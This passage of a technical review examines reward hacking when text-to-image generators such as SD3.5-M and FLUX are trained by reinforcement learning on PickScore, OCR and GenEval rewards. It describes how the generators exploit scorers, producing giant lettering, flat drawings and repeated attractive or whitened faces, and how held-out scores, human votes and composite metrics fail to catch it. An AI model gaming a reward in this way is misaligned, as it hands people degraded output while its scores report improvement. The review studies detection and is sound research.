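The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 1 to every score leaves them unchanged, and the training data cannot determine where zero should be. But a ratio of scores depends on where zero is, so shifting every score changes the gold score even though the pictures are identical. With 1 added to every ImageReward score, the PickScore run's ratio becomes 2.40/2.06, or about 1.17, and its gold score falls from 1.16 to 1.11. With 1 subtracted, the ratio is 0.40/0.06, or about 6.7, and the gold score is 2.9. The same subtraction would give the GenEval run a gold score of −0.26.

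The problem gets worse when the base model's score is close to zero. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average ImageReward of 0.11. When they generated 64 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest ImageReward, the average rose to 1.34, or 12.6 times the baseline. Selecting by PickScore instead raised it to 0.70, or 6.6 times the baseline. People preferred both sets of selected images to the baseline about equally often, 73% and 72% of the time.

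When the score before training is negative, the ratio can reverse the result. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained BrushNet, a model that fills in missing parts of pictures. Its ImageReward on one benchmark was −1.296 before training, and one training run lowered it to −1.364. Dividing the new score by the old one gives 1.05, so the gold-score formula would show a 5% improvement. Another run raised the score to 0.128, which gives a ratio of −0.10.

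HPSv2 has the opposite problem, since its scores vary little compared with their distance from zero. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of four images for one prompt whose HPSv2 scores range from 0.3457 to 0.3530, with a standard deviation of 0.0026. PickScore training raised the average HPSv2 by 0.036, about 14 times that standard deviation, but this enters the gold score as a gain of only 12%. One group of images is not enough to set a scale, especially as scores also differ between prompts, but it illustrates that a percentage of the base value is a poor measure of the size of a change.

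A better composite would divide each change by the standard deviation of the base model's own scores, which removes the effect of each scale's zero point and units. Researchers could also report the share of prompts on which the trained model's image outscores the base model's. Neither change would make the gold score work as a check on the PickScore run, because all three components rose, and any composite that gives them positive weights would have risen too.

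### How far the check was held out

The gold score uses held-out reward models, but the prompts are another matter. HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward all score images made for the PickScore task's test prompts. For the GenEval and OCR models these prompts are unfamiliar, which makes the check demanding. For the PickScore model they are new prompts of the same kind as in training, so 1.16 says less about what happened elsewhere. (Flow-GRPO's DrawBench scores had also risen after PickScore training, which makes a hidden decline on other prompts less likely.)

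*GRPO-Guard* plots proxy and gold scores over time for GenEval and OCR, but not for the PickScore task. The gold score in those plots is PickScore, which can't serve as a held-out check on a model trained to maximize it. The table gives one result per run, at a different number of steps for each task, so readers can't tell whether the faces converged early or late in the 1,020 steps, or whether the gold score had already peaked.

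### Why preference models rise together

Some agreement between reward models is legitimate, since better pictures should score higher on all of them. In Xu and colleagues' selection experiment, choosing images by PickScore raised the ImageReward score nearly half as much as choosing by ImageReward itself, and people liked the images PickScore chose. But reward models can also agree because they share a mistake, and it is hard to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

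The models could easily share mistakes. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from the same large version of CLIP, ViT-H/14, as *ReNO* (2024) notes. The training images for both ImageReward and HPSv2 came from prompts in DiffusionDB, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026). This overlap doesn't prove that the models make the same errors, but several experiments have looked for shared errors directly.

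*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) is the most relevant study. It used an editing network to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, including age, hair colour and attractiveness, one at a time in 100 photographs of faces. It then measured how closely each reward model's score correlated with the strength of each edit. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of the 40 attributes for both PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68), a later version of HPSv2. CLIP without preference training showed no such pattern, so the bias seems to come from the human choices used in training and not from the network the models share with CLIP.

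ImageReward was less affected. Its correlation with attractiveness was 0.30, only the fourth-strongest, and it vanished when a language model wrote a specific caption for each image. The study did not test UnifiedReward. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlations were weaker, at 0.23 for PickScore and 0.29 for HPSv2.1. The effect on any one picture is modest, but reinforcement learning can exploit it in every picture that includes a person.

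If PickScore training moves all faces towards one attractive type, HPSv2 should also rise because of that convergence. Mannering and colleagues observed something like this when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with a different training method. Faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. The effect can also override the prompt. They asked the generator PixArt-α for an unattractive face and adjusted its starting noise to increase HPSv2.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a separate network rated the original faces 0.15 for attractiveness and the adjusted faces 0.87. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though it is supposed to reward agreement with the prompt.

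In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues found a similar convergence in race. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt only said "a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise a reward. Of the faces first classified as non-White, 89.2% were classified as White after optimization for HPSv2, and 76.1% after optimization for ImageReward. HPSv2 and ImageReward are two of the three components of the gold score. PickScore also ranked White faces higher when images differed mainly in race and gender, though by a smaller margin. The experiments show that two held-out scores can both reward a loss of variety, but the percentages don't carry over to a trained SD3.5-M because the experiments used older, faster generators and changed only the noise.

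Held-out scores can also fall. Yuan and colleagues found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to darker and simpler ones. When they trained BrushNet on image pairs ranked by PickScore, its average HPSv2 score fell slightly below the untrained model's, so a held-out HPSv2 would have revealed a problem. But when they did the same with FLUX.1 Fill, a flow-matching model whose pictures are plainer to begin with, HPSv2 rose. Whether the two scores move together thus depends partly on the generator, and they did so in FLUX.1 Fill, which is closer to the generators discussed here.

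The same study also used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is not one of the preference models, to grade each result for aesthetics, structure and agreement with the prompt. As the amount of training data selected by HPSv2 grew, the scores from ImageReward, PickScore and Aesthetic Score kept improving, but GPT-4's grades fell markedly in the later stages. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the preference models share a bias. Like them, GPT-4 graded one picture at a time, so it would have missed repeated faces.

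### The human evaluation

Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare GRPO-Guard's images with those from the older methods, using 100 pairs for each of the GenEval and OCR tasks. The voters clearly favoured GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall. This supports the gold score on these two tasks, where it fell, but the comparison left out the PickScore task, the only one where the gold score contradicts the pictures. It also left out the base model, so the votes can't show whether GRPO-Guard's GenEval model, at 0.89, is worse than SD3.5-M.

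Votes on PickScore pairs might not have exposed the problem anyway, because comparing single pictures doesn't reveal repetition and people share the bias that the reward models learned from them. Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank faces, including real photographs presented as AI-generated. Participants tended to give higher ranks to the real faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about fidelity and quality. A model that always draws the same beautiful face could easily win a pairwise vote. Testing for repetition would require showing voters images from several seeds for each model and asking which set is more varied.

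The supplement to the CVPR version leaves the human evaluation unchanged but adds a comparison with the KL penalty, at a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, and GRPO-Guard reached a higher gold score both with and without it. But Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only on the OCR task. They did not test whether GRPO-Guard preserves as much variety as the penalty on PickScore, where Flow-GRPO's image panels suggest that the penalty preserves it.

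## GDRO: human votes set against an automatic judge

The people who voted on GRPO-Guard's images never saw one from the base model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (January 2026), in *GDRO*, included the base model, FLUX.1-dev, in their vote. They also checked whether UnifiedReward, the vision-language model that grades images, gave lower scores where people saw damage. (This is a different team from the ones behind *GRPO-Guard* and UnifiedReward, whose first authors are also named Wang.)

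The paper mainly introduces a training method, group-level direct reward optimization (GDRO). Before training, FLUX.1-dev generates a group of 16 images for each prompt and a scorer grades them. Training reuses these images instead of generating new ones. GDRO gives each image an implicit reward, which is higher the more the trained network improves on the base network at predicting that image's velocity. Training makes the implicit rewards in each group follow the scorer's grades. Only differences within a group matter, so the objective can improve while even the best image becomes less likely, which hurts picture quality. GDRO therefore adds a term that keeps each group's best image likely. It reached an OCR score of 0.87 in about 30 GPU hours, compared with 60 for Flow-GRPO.

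The GDRO paper compares its method mainly with Flow-GRPO. It gives Flow-GRPO's group size and learning rate but not the strength of any KL penalty, so the results don't test Liu and colleagues' claim about penalized runs. They are more useful for showing what hacking looks like and how well UnifiedReward reflects it.

### Giant lettering and flat drawings

On the OCR task, Flow-GRPO makes the lettering bigger and bolder and turns it to face the viewer. In one example, a map becomes a giant banner and everything on the map disappears. *GRPO-Guard* also reports that text grows, so the effect isn't limited to one team's runs. Large upright letters are easy for the OCR software to recognize, and covering up the scene doesn't lower the reward. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, contrast OCR with rewards like PickScore, which take the whole image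 into account. They expect damage to be harder to notice under PickScore because the images still look good.

On GenEval, photographs turn into nearly flat drawings with plain backgrounds and badly proportioned objects. These images also get full marks, and the empty background probably makes the objects easier for the detector to find. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) likewise treats white backgrounds as a sign of lost quality under another training method, DiffusionNFT. Prompts for a dog, two trains or a wine glass all produce the same plain style, which may also be a case of cross-prompt homogenization, though Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

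### Correct text that scores 0.50

In another example, the base model produces slanted text with mistakes. After GDRO training, the text is still slanted, but a person can see that it is correct. The OCR software can't read it properly at that angle and scores it 0.50. Flow-GRPO's version has large, upright text and scores 1.0, but the text dominates the picture and details from the prompt are missing.

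Wang and colleagues call the score of 0.50 reward misalignment, which they distinguish from reward hacking. The scorer gives one good picture too low a score, and the generator gains nothing from the error. But misalignment can lead to hacking. Suppose half of a group's images have correct slanted text and score 0.50, and the other half have large upright text and score 1.0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then pushes the generator away from slanted text as strongly as if the words were wrong.

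A higher OCR score can therefore mean that the text is more often correct, or only that software finds it easier to read.

### What people chose

In the user study, 21 people looked at 20 sets of images for randomly chosen OCR prompts. Each set had one image from the base model, one from GDRO and one from each of two stages of Flow-GRPO training. They picked a winner for text accuracy, for agreement with the prompt and for general quality, or declared a tie among the three trained models.

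| Model (OCR score) | Quality | Agreement with prompt | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training (0.58) | 33.10% | 26.67% | 1.90% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 33.81% | 33.10% | 5.48% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 17.86% | 16.90% | 3.81% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 8.09% | 9.52% | 6.19% |
| Tie among the trained models | 7.14% | 13.81% | 82.62% |

On text accuracy, 347 of the 420 votes were ties. Wang and colleagues conclude that the three trained models are about equally accurate, even though their OCR scores differ. Twenty prompts are too few to establish that. If the weaker model scored 0.8 lower on one prompt in ten, its average would be 0.08 lower, but only about two of the 20 sets would show a difference. Still, the votes suggest that most of the text was already fine at an OCR score of 0.87, so further training had little to fix.

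On quality, the base model won almost twice as many votes as Flow-GRPO at 0.87 and four times as many as Flow-GRPO at 0.95. GDRO did about as well as the base model. If quality alone is the true reward, both stages of Flow-GRPO count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But someone who needs a legible sign might still prefer the Flow-GRPO image to a better-looking one with a spelling mistake. The study had no question about which image was best overall, so it can't show how people would weigh quality against text accuracy.

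The 420 votes are not independent, because all 21 people voted on the same 20 sets. The base model leads Flow-GRPO at 0.87 by 15 percentage points. The standard error of that lead would be about 3 points if the votes were independent, and about 16 points if everyone had agreed on every set, which would in effect leave only 20 observations. The true figure is somewhere between, and the paper doesn't report how often people agreed. The 25-point lead over Flow-GRPO at 0.95 is less likely to be due to chance, since it is nearly two standard errors even if everyone agreed.

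A larger vote had similar results. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 12 experts compare pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 3, with 100 prompts for each reward. Flow-GRPO did worse than the base model on aesthetics and quality after OCR training, and on quality after PickScore training. However, every quality score rose after PickScore training in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and in GRPO-Guard, so people may notice damage that the scoring models miss.

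Neither vote could reveal a loss of diversity, because people saw only one image per model for each prompt. Wang and colleagues did not run a vote on GenEval, so the evidence about the flat drawings comes from images printed in the paper and UnifiedReward.

The study compares GDRO with Flow-GRPO at the same OCR score, so a method can't look safer just because it has learned less. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) also compares models at equal reward, because hacking gets worse as training continues. It generates 64 images per prompt, so it can also measure diversity.

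### UnifiedReward's scores

UnifiedReward was trained to grade generated images, partly on human ratings from 1 to 5 and partly on labels recording which elements of a prompt were present. In the paper that introduced it, Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human preferences on 70.9% of image pairs excluding ties and 54.8% including them. The GDRO study uses UnifiedReward's separate scores for prompt alignment, coherence and style. According to the model page, *Unified-Reward-7B*, these scores were introduced with version 2.0 in September 2025, so the accuracy figures for the original version may not apply to them.

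| Model | Task score | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OCR task** | | | | | |
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.584 | 3.257 | 3.762 | 3.258 | 0.449 |
| GDRO, step 300 | 0.872 | 3.276 | 3.743 | 3.237 | 0.570 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.288 | 3.734 | 3.177 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.116 | 3.714 | 3.053 | 0.481 |
| **GenEval task** | | | | | |
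| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 | 0.465 |
| GDRO, step 700 | 0.852 | 3.428 | 3.575 | 3.165 | 0.515 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 680 | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 | 0.476 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 920 | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 | 0.464 |

(The last column combines the others by a formula explained below. For GDRO on OCR the formula gives 0.565, not the 0.570 that the paper prints, but GDRO has the highest score either way.)

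The style and coherence scores fall on both tasks as Flow-GRPO's images get worse. On OCR, both scores rank the four models in the same order as the quality votes, except that the base model comes slightly ahead of GDRO instead of slightly behind. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ranking of four models would match the votes at least this well one time in six.

The drops are also small. On a scale from 1 to 5, Flow-GRPO at step 160 is 0.08 below the base model in style and 0.03 below it in coherence, yet it won about half as many quality votes. Someone who saw those scores without the votes could describe quality as unchanged. Han and colleagues found something similar when they trained SD3.5-M on pairs of better and worse images for the OCR task. The FlowDPO method noticeably damaged the images, but the average UnifiedReward only fell from 3.03 to 2.89, while HPSv3 fell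 from 8.68 to 6.83. The two scales have different units, so we can't tell from these numbers which model is more sensitive, but a drop of 0.14 in UnifiedReward is not negligible.

### Why alignment rises on GenEval

Unlike the other two scores, alignment rises on GenEval, from 3.297 for the base model to 3.446 for Flow-GRPO at step 920, even though the latter has the worst images of the four. This happens partly because the prompts describe objects, such as two trains, or a yellow dining table and a pink dog, and don't mention scenery, lighting or texture. A flat drawing of two trains on a blank background therefore matches everything in its prompt except the word "photo". Alignment also improves because the trained model gets the number, colour and position of the objects right more often.

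OCR prompts are much more detailed. One describes a suitcase with a sticker on a wooden table, with sunlight coming through a window. If the sticker fills the picture, the table and sunlight are lost, and alignment should fall. In the OCR run, alignment rises to 3.288 as the text becomes more accurate, then falls to 3.116 as the rest of the scene disappears.

At step 160, Flow-GRPO has the highest UnifiedReward alignment score of the four models, but people chose it less often than the base model for agreement with the prompt. The results may differ because people had already judged the text in the images in a separate question and could concentrate on the rest of the scene, whereas UnifiedReward's alignment score covers both.

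A rise in alignment is therefore poor evidence against hacking, especially on short prompts. The same applies to CLIPScore, which some later studies use as such evidence. *GenEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, asked human raters about the realism of the objects separately from how well the image fitted its caption.

### The corrected score

Wang and colleagues combine the task score r with UnifiedReward in a single number:

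corrected score = r·(u − 3) + 0.2.

On OCR, u is the average of alignment, coherence and style. For Flow-GRPO at step 160, u is 3.400, so the corrected score is

0.871 × 0.400 + 0.2 ≈ 0.548.

At step 400, u is 3.295, which gives

0.954 × 0.295 + 0.2 ≈ 0.481.

The reward has gone up and the corrected score has gone down, in agreement with the votes.

This result depends on subtracting 3 from u. Between the two steps, r grows by 9% while u − 3 shrinks by 26%, so their product falls. But UnifiedReward's scale starts at 1, so subtracting 1 would be at least as natural. Since u − 1 shrinks by only 4%, the product would then rise, and the corrected score would be higher for the model with the giant lettering. The same is true of any constant below about 2.19. Wang and colleagues chose 3 because u mostly lies between 3 and 4. If u ever fell below 3, the product would be negative, and a higher task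 score would lower the corrected score. The 0.2 doesn't affect any comparison, and they added it only to make the charts easier to draw.

Even with the constant at 3, the corrected score is a poor guide to whether a model has become worse than the base model. Flow-GRPO at step 400 scores 0.481 and the base model 0.449, although the base model won four times as many quality votes. In the formula, the gain from better text outweighs the loss of quality. Some users might accept that trade, but the study did not ask voters whether they would.

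Wang and colleagues plot the corrected score over the whole run and treat its peak as the start of reward hacking. On GenEval, Flow-GRPO reaches that peak after about 100 of its 340 GPU hours. The peak is where further losses in quality begin to outweigh further gains in the task score under the formula's weighting, so the images may have started to get worse well before then.

For GenEval, the average u includes only coherence and style. Wang and colleagues left out alignment because they had seen it rise along with the hacking. With all three sub-scores, Flow-GRPO's corrected score would have risen slightly between steps 680 and 920, from 0.507 to 0.509, instead of falling from 0.476 to 0.464. Their reason is sound, since the short prompts do explain why alignment rises. But they chose the sub-scores that fell in these runs, so the fall of the corrected score in the same runs is not independent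 evidence that the formula works. A proper test would settle the formula before comparing it with new votes, preferably on GenEval, which had no votes.

In its favour, the corrected score also fell when other training runs degraded the images. DPO (direct preference optimization), an older method that learns from pairs of images, raised the GenEval score from 0.618 to 0.649, but some of its images became badly degraded and its corrected score dropped from 0.465 to 0.416. GDRO itself failed on the OCR task when β, which controls how closely it stays to the base model, was 6 instead of 12. It reached an OCR score of 0.85 within 100 steps, but the images were striped and badly degraded, and the corrected score fell sharply.

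These tests also helped determine the group size and β values used for GDRO in the final comparison. The chosen settings did best on the corrected score, which gives GDRO some advantage over Flow-GRPO when they are compared on that score. The human votes are better evidence for GDRO, at least on OCR.

Wang and colleagues write that UnifiedReward can indicate the trend of reward hacking but not its precise degree, and they call for a more accurate and interpretable metric. They also note that GDRO's corrected score doesn't keep rising, so the method doesn't prevent hacking entirely.

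UnifiedReward also has biases. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues used it as the training reward for FLUX.1-dev, and the images became unnaturally dark while its score kept rising. ImageReward, PickScore and Aesthetic Score, which were not used in training, also ended higher than for the base model. The GDRO study uses UnifiedReward only as a check, so the generator is not trained directly to raise its score. But a method that happened to darken its images might get a better corrected score as a result, and those three held-out scores might not reveal the problem.

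## Adding more reward models: ensembles, artifact detectors and fewer independent checks

If one reward model is biased, as UnifiedReward is toward dark images, a natural remedy is to add others that don't share the bias. Many studies therefore train on several reward models at once. This also lets a paper report more scores, and improvement on eight scores looks more convincing than improvement on two.

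Averaging helps against errors that only one model makes. Suppose three reward models use the same scale, and a trick raises one score by 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The average rises by 0.1. Under the formula for the ideal policy with β = 0.1, an image with the trick becomes exp(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as an image without it that was equally common before training. Training on the fooled model alone would make it exp(0.3/0.1) ≈ 20 times as likely. If the trick raises all three scores by 0.3, the average also rises by 0.3 and the ratio is again about 20. The benefit therefore depends on how much the models' errors differ, and the experiments on faces suggest that preference models share some errors.

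### What single and combined rewards taught one generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards for about 3,000 steps each. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, so the details may differ for flow-matching models. But the rewards are of familiar kinds: HPSv2 for human preference, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

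Each reward mainly improved related scores. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM had the opposite effect and also lowered DeQA. The HPSv2 model made images with garish, oversaturated colours, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The other two models made simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.

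Hong and colleagues then trained on HPSv2 and the detector together. The gains were steadier, but the images were still oversaturated because HPSv2 continued to dominate the training. All four models, including this one, also drew broken structures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

They tested the models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each image on three criteria, which are combined into a total called WiScore: consistency with the prompt (70%), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%). The results for the larger version of Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, were as follows.

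| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | WiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| HPSv2, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

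(ArtifactReward is a detector of visual flaws that Hong and colleagues built, described below.)

If WiScore is taken as the true reward, training on HPSv2 alone was reward hacking, since the model scored below the base model. Training on the detector alone made almost no difference, but training on both rewards together beat the base model on all three grades. These scores are more favorable than the paper's conclusion that combining rewards only partly solves the problem. That conclusion is based on the printed images and the training curves, where the saturation and the broken structures persist. T2I-R1, an earlier recipe, used four rewards but did only about as well on WISE as HPSv2 and the detector.

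Results for the smaller version of Janus-Pro are a reason to be careful with GPT-4o's grades. Even the model trained on HPSv2 alone beat its base model on all three grades, and realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452. The base model may have been weak enough for training to improve it despite the artifacts, or GPT-4o may not mark the artifacts down much.

### Flaws that most scores overlook

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models detect artifacts. The two images in each pair share a prompt, but human judges found artifacts in only one. A reward model gets one point for scoring the artifact-free image higher and half a point for a tie.

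| Score | Intact image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPSv2 and DeQA pick the intact image barely more often than chance. Aesthetic Score does worse, picking it 84 times when random guessing would pick it about 101 times, give or take 7. Combining scores this weak helps little. If three models are each right 53% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 54.5% of the time. Three models as good as ImageReward would reach 76%, but only if their errors were independent.

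One pair of images, for a photo of a handbag to the left of a toaster, shows how an ensemble can fail. HPSv2 gives the intact image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, ORM gives them 0.60 and 1.0, and the detector gives both 0.9. Any ensemble that combines these three scores with positive weights ranks the flawed image higher.

UnifiedReward's accuracy was 0.65 for a different reason. It gave both images the same score in 92 of the 202 pairs, but when the scores differed, it scored the intact one higher 78% of the time. It is coarse rather than misleading, so its average over enough images could still reveal an increase in artifacts. This fits the small but correctly ordered drops in the GDRO study.

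### How Hong and colleagues built and tested ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward is a question put to an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hong and colleagues started by asking whether the image has any artifacts that look unrealistic. An automatic procedure then improved the wording using about 200 labelled images. In each round it collected images that the model had misjudged, generated explanations of what went wrong, rewrote the question accordingly and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. One resulting question directs the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The network's weights never change. The reward is

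p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers.

ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 may not be an independent result, because the paper does not say whether the 202 test pairs are separate from the images used to choose the question's wording. If they overlap, some of ArtifactReward's lead comes from fitting the question to the test, an advantage no other score in the table had.

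The tests on trained generators are more independent, because other networks score the images. On WISE, adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and the detector raised the larger model's realism from 0.570 to 0.647. Aesthetic quality fell from 0.676 to 0.588, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. Consistency with the prompt stayed at 0.478, so the model didn't avoid artifacts by leaving out things the prompt asked for. On EvalAlign, a benchmark with its own fine-tuned judge, the faithfulness score of the smaller model trained on HPSv2 rose from 0.76 to 0.93. (In the larger model's EvalAlign results, two pairs of scores for different training rewards agree to four decimals, which looks like a copying error.) The result was less favourable on LMM4LMM, which uses two other fine-tuned judges. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and the detector changed the larger model's total from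 1.0156 to 1.0152.

All of these judges are automatic, and no people voted on the trained models or counted the artifacts in their images. Hong and colleagues also did not test GPT-4o or the benchmark judges on the 202 pairs, which would have shown whether those judges can detect the flaws that ArtifactReward is meant to remove. The tests provide fair evidence that ArtifactReward makes images look more realistic to several other models, but no evidence about variety, which the paper describes only from looking at images.

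Individual rewards can also remain exploitable when more are added. *AR-GRPO* (2025) trained another autoregressive generator on CLIP, HPSv2, an image quality score and a vision-language model's answers to several questions. It still had to round the CLIP and HPSv2 scores to three levels (0.5, 1 and 1.5) to limit hacking of those two rewards. The resulting ties would weaken a check, but they can be useful in a training reward because a slightly more vivid picture gets no extra reward unless its score reaches the next level.

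### The case for mixing rewards

The case for adding a reward is strongest when it has little in common with the others. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, built such a reward from prompts about coloured shapes, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. A program finds the shapes from their pixels and checks their count, colour and position by fixed rules. It uses no learned model, so it can't share a preference with PickScore for attractive faces or vivid colours.

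Li and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO on several mixtures of tasks. One mixture combined the shapes task with GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval that replaces the object detector with a vision-language model. Compared with training on GenEval2 alone, the mixture raised all ten scores other than the shape score. People preferred its images 58.6% of the time on 160 ordinary prompts (confidence interval 52.6% to 64.6%).

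They also added the shapes to a mixture of five rewards: GenEval, GenEval2, OCR, PickScore and UnifiedReward. All five scores not used in training (HPSv2.1, HPSv3, CLIPScore, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward) rose, with HPSv3 going from 8.14 to 8.44. But OCR accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.826, which Li and colleagues attributed to the smaller share of OCR prompts. They did not hold a vote on this mixture.

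In these mixtures, each prompt keeps its own scorer instead of receiving an average of scores, so an image for a PickScore prompt is still scored only by PickScore. If mixing helps, it is because one network is trained on all the tasks, and a tendency that raises scores on one kind of prompt may lower them on another.

Training on the shapes alone shows why an accurate reward isn't sufficient. People preferred that model to SD3.5-M 71.6% of the time on ordinary prompts, but HPSv2.1 and Aesthetic Score fell slightly, and for one DrawBench prompt it drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. The program graded the shapes correctly but doesn't grade shading, and the model was trained only to draw flat shapes. Adding GenEval2 restored the shading.

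### When a check becomes a reward

Once researchers train on a score, it is no longer an independent check. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear example in *Flow-DPPO*, because they used the same scores for training and evaluation. Their method limits each update by the exact KL divergence between the old and new models, instead of capping the probability ratio of each sample. They compared it with GRPO-Guard and other methods, once with GenEval2 as the only reward and once with GenEval2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 weighted equally. The table shows their results for FLUX.2 klein, a newer flow-matching model. The last three columns use prompts from the PickScore task, on which none of the models had trained.

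| Model | GenEval2 | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein before training | 25.4 | 0.254 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| GRPO-Guard, GenEval2 only | 82.8 | 0.230 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
| GRPO-Guard, four rewards | 49.0 | 0.269 | 21.99 | 0.349 |
| Flow-DPPO, GenEval2 only | 85.1 | 0.278 | 21.27 | 0.285 |
| Flow-DPPO, four rewards | 57.7 | 0.282 | 22.90 | 0.368 |

In the runs with one reward, the last three scores are independent checks because training did not reward them. GRPO-Guard improves on GenEval2 but gets worse on all three, while Flow-DPPO improves on all three.

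In the runs with four rewards, GRPO-Guard's HPSv2 ends at 0.349, more than twice its value with one reward. The extra rewards may have prevented the damage, or the model may have learned to produce features that HPSv2 scores highly. The table can't distinguish these explanations because training maximized the scores needed to tell them apart. Ping and colleagues call the last three columns out-of-domain, but that applies only to the prompts, not to the reward models. New prompts can reveal reward hacking that works only on GenEval2's short descriptions, but not hacking that raises HPSv2 on any prompt, such as oversaturating colours.

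The models trained on four rewards also scored much lower on the main task. Flow-DPPO's GenEval2 score was 57.7 with four rewards and 85.1 with one, and GRPO-Guard's was 49.0 and 82.8. This may explain some of the apparent protection, since a model optimized less strongly for one scorer may also exploit it less. A comparison at equal GenEval2 scores, like the GDRO study's comparison at equal OCR scores, would separate this effect from that of the extra rewards themselves. On SD3.5-M, models trained on four rewards also ended further from the base model than those trained on one, for all five methods whose KL divergence Ping and colleagues report.

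Ping and colleagues report early reward hacking of PickScore and HPSv2 in their four-reward runs. A moderate KL penalty (β = 0.001) suppressed it and led to a higher final GenEval2 score without lowering the other final rewards. This suggests that the rewards compete, and that preference scores can dominate the early updates because they are easier to raise. The evidence consists of reward curves, though, and a fast-rising reward doesn't by itself show whether the images are improving or the reward model is being exploited. Held-out scores would have helped, but the preference scores in the study were already part of the reward.

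### Eight scores and three checks

*V-GRPO* (2026) trained SD3.5-M in five stages on GenEval, OCR, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore. The resulting model matched the PickScore of Flow-GRPO's model trained on PickScore alone, whose GenEval score had dropped from 0.63 to 0.54. The V-GRPO model scored 0.91 on both GenEval and OCR. A user who wants correct objects, legible text and attractive pictures from one generator would have good reason to choose it.

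The same table of eight scores is weaker evidence against hacking than it appears. The study counts CLIPScore, UnifiedReward and Aesthetic Score as out-of-domain checks, but CLIPScore was also a training reward. Three scores were not used in training: UnifiedReward, which rose from 3.03 to 3.43, Aesthetic Score, from 5.36 to 6.02, and ImageReward, from 0.85 to 1.52. All three also rose in Flow-GRPO's unpenalized PickScore run, in which different seeds gave nearly identical pictures, so their rise here doesn't show whether the model kept its variety.

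On FLUX.1-dev, the V-GRPO model was trained on HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and the comparison with other methods reports only those four scores, with no held-out metric. The scores show how well the method optimizes its rewards, which is the main purpose of the comparison. To limit reward hacking, the trained model ran only the first 80% of the generation steps in these tests, and the original FLUX.1-dev finished the image. The scores therefore describe the two models combined, and the trained model alone might show more damage.

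### Choosing a score that can fall
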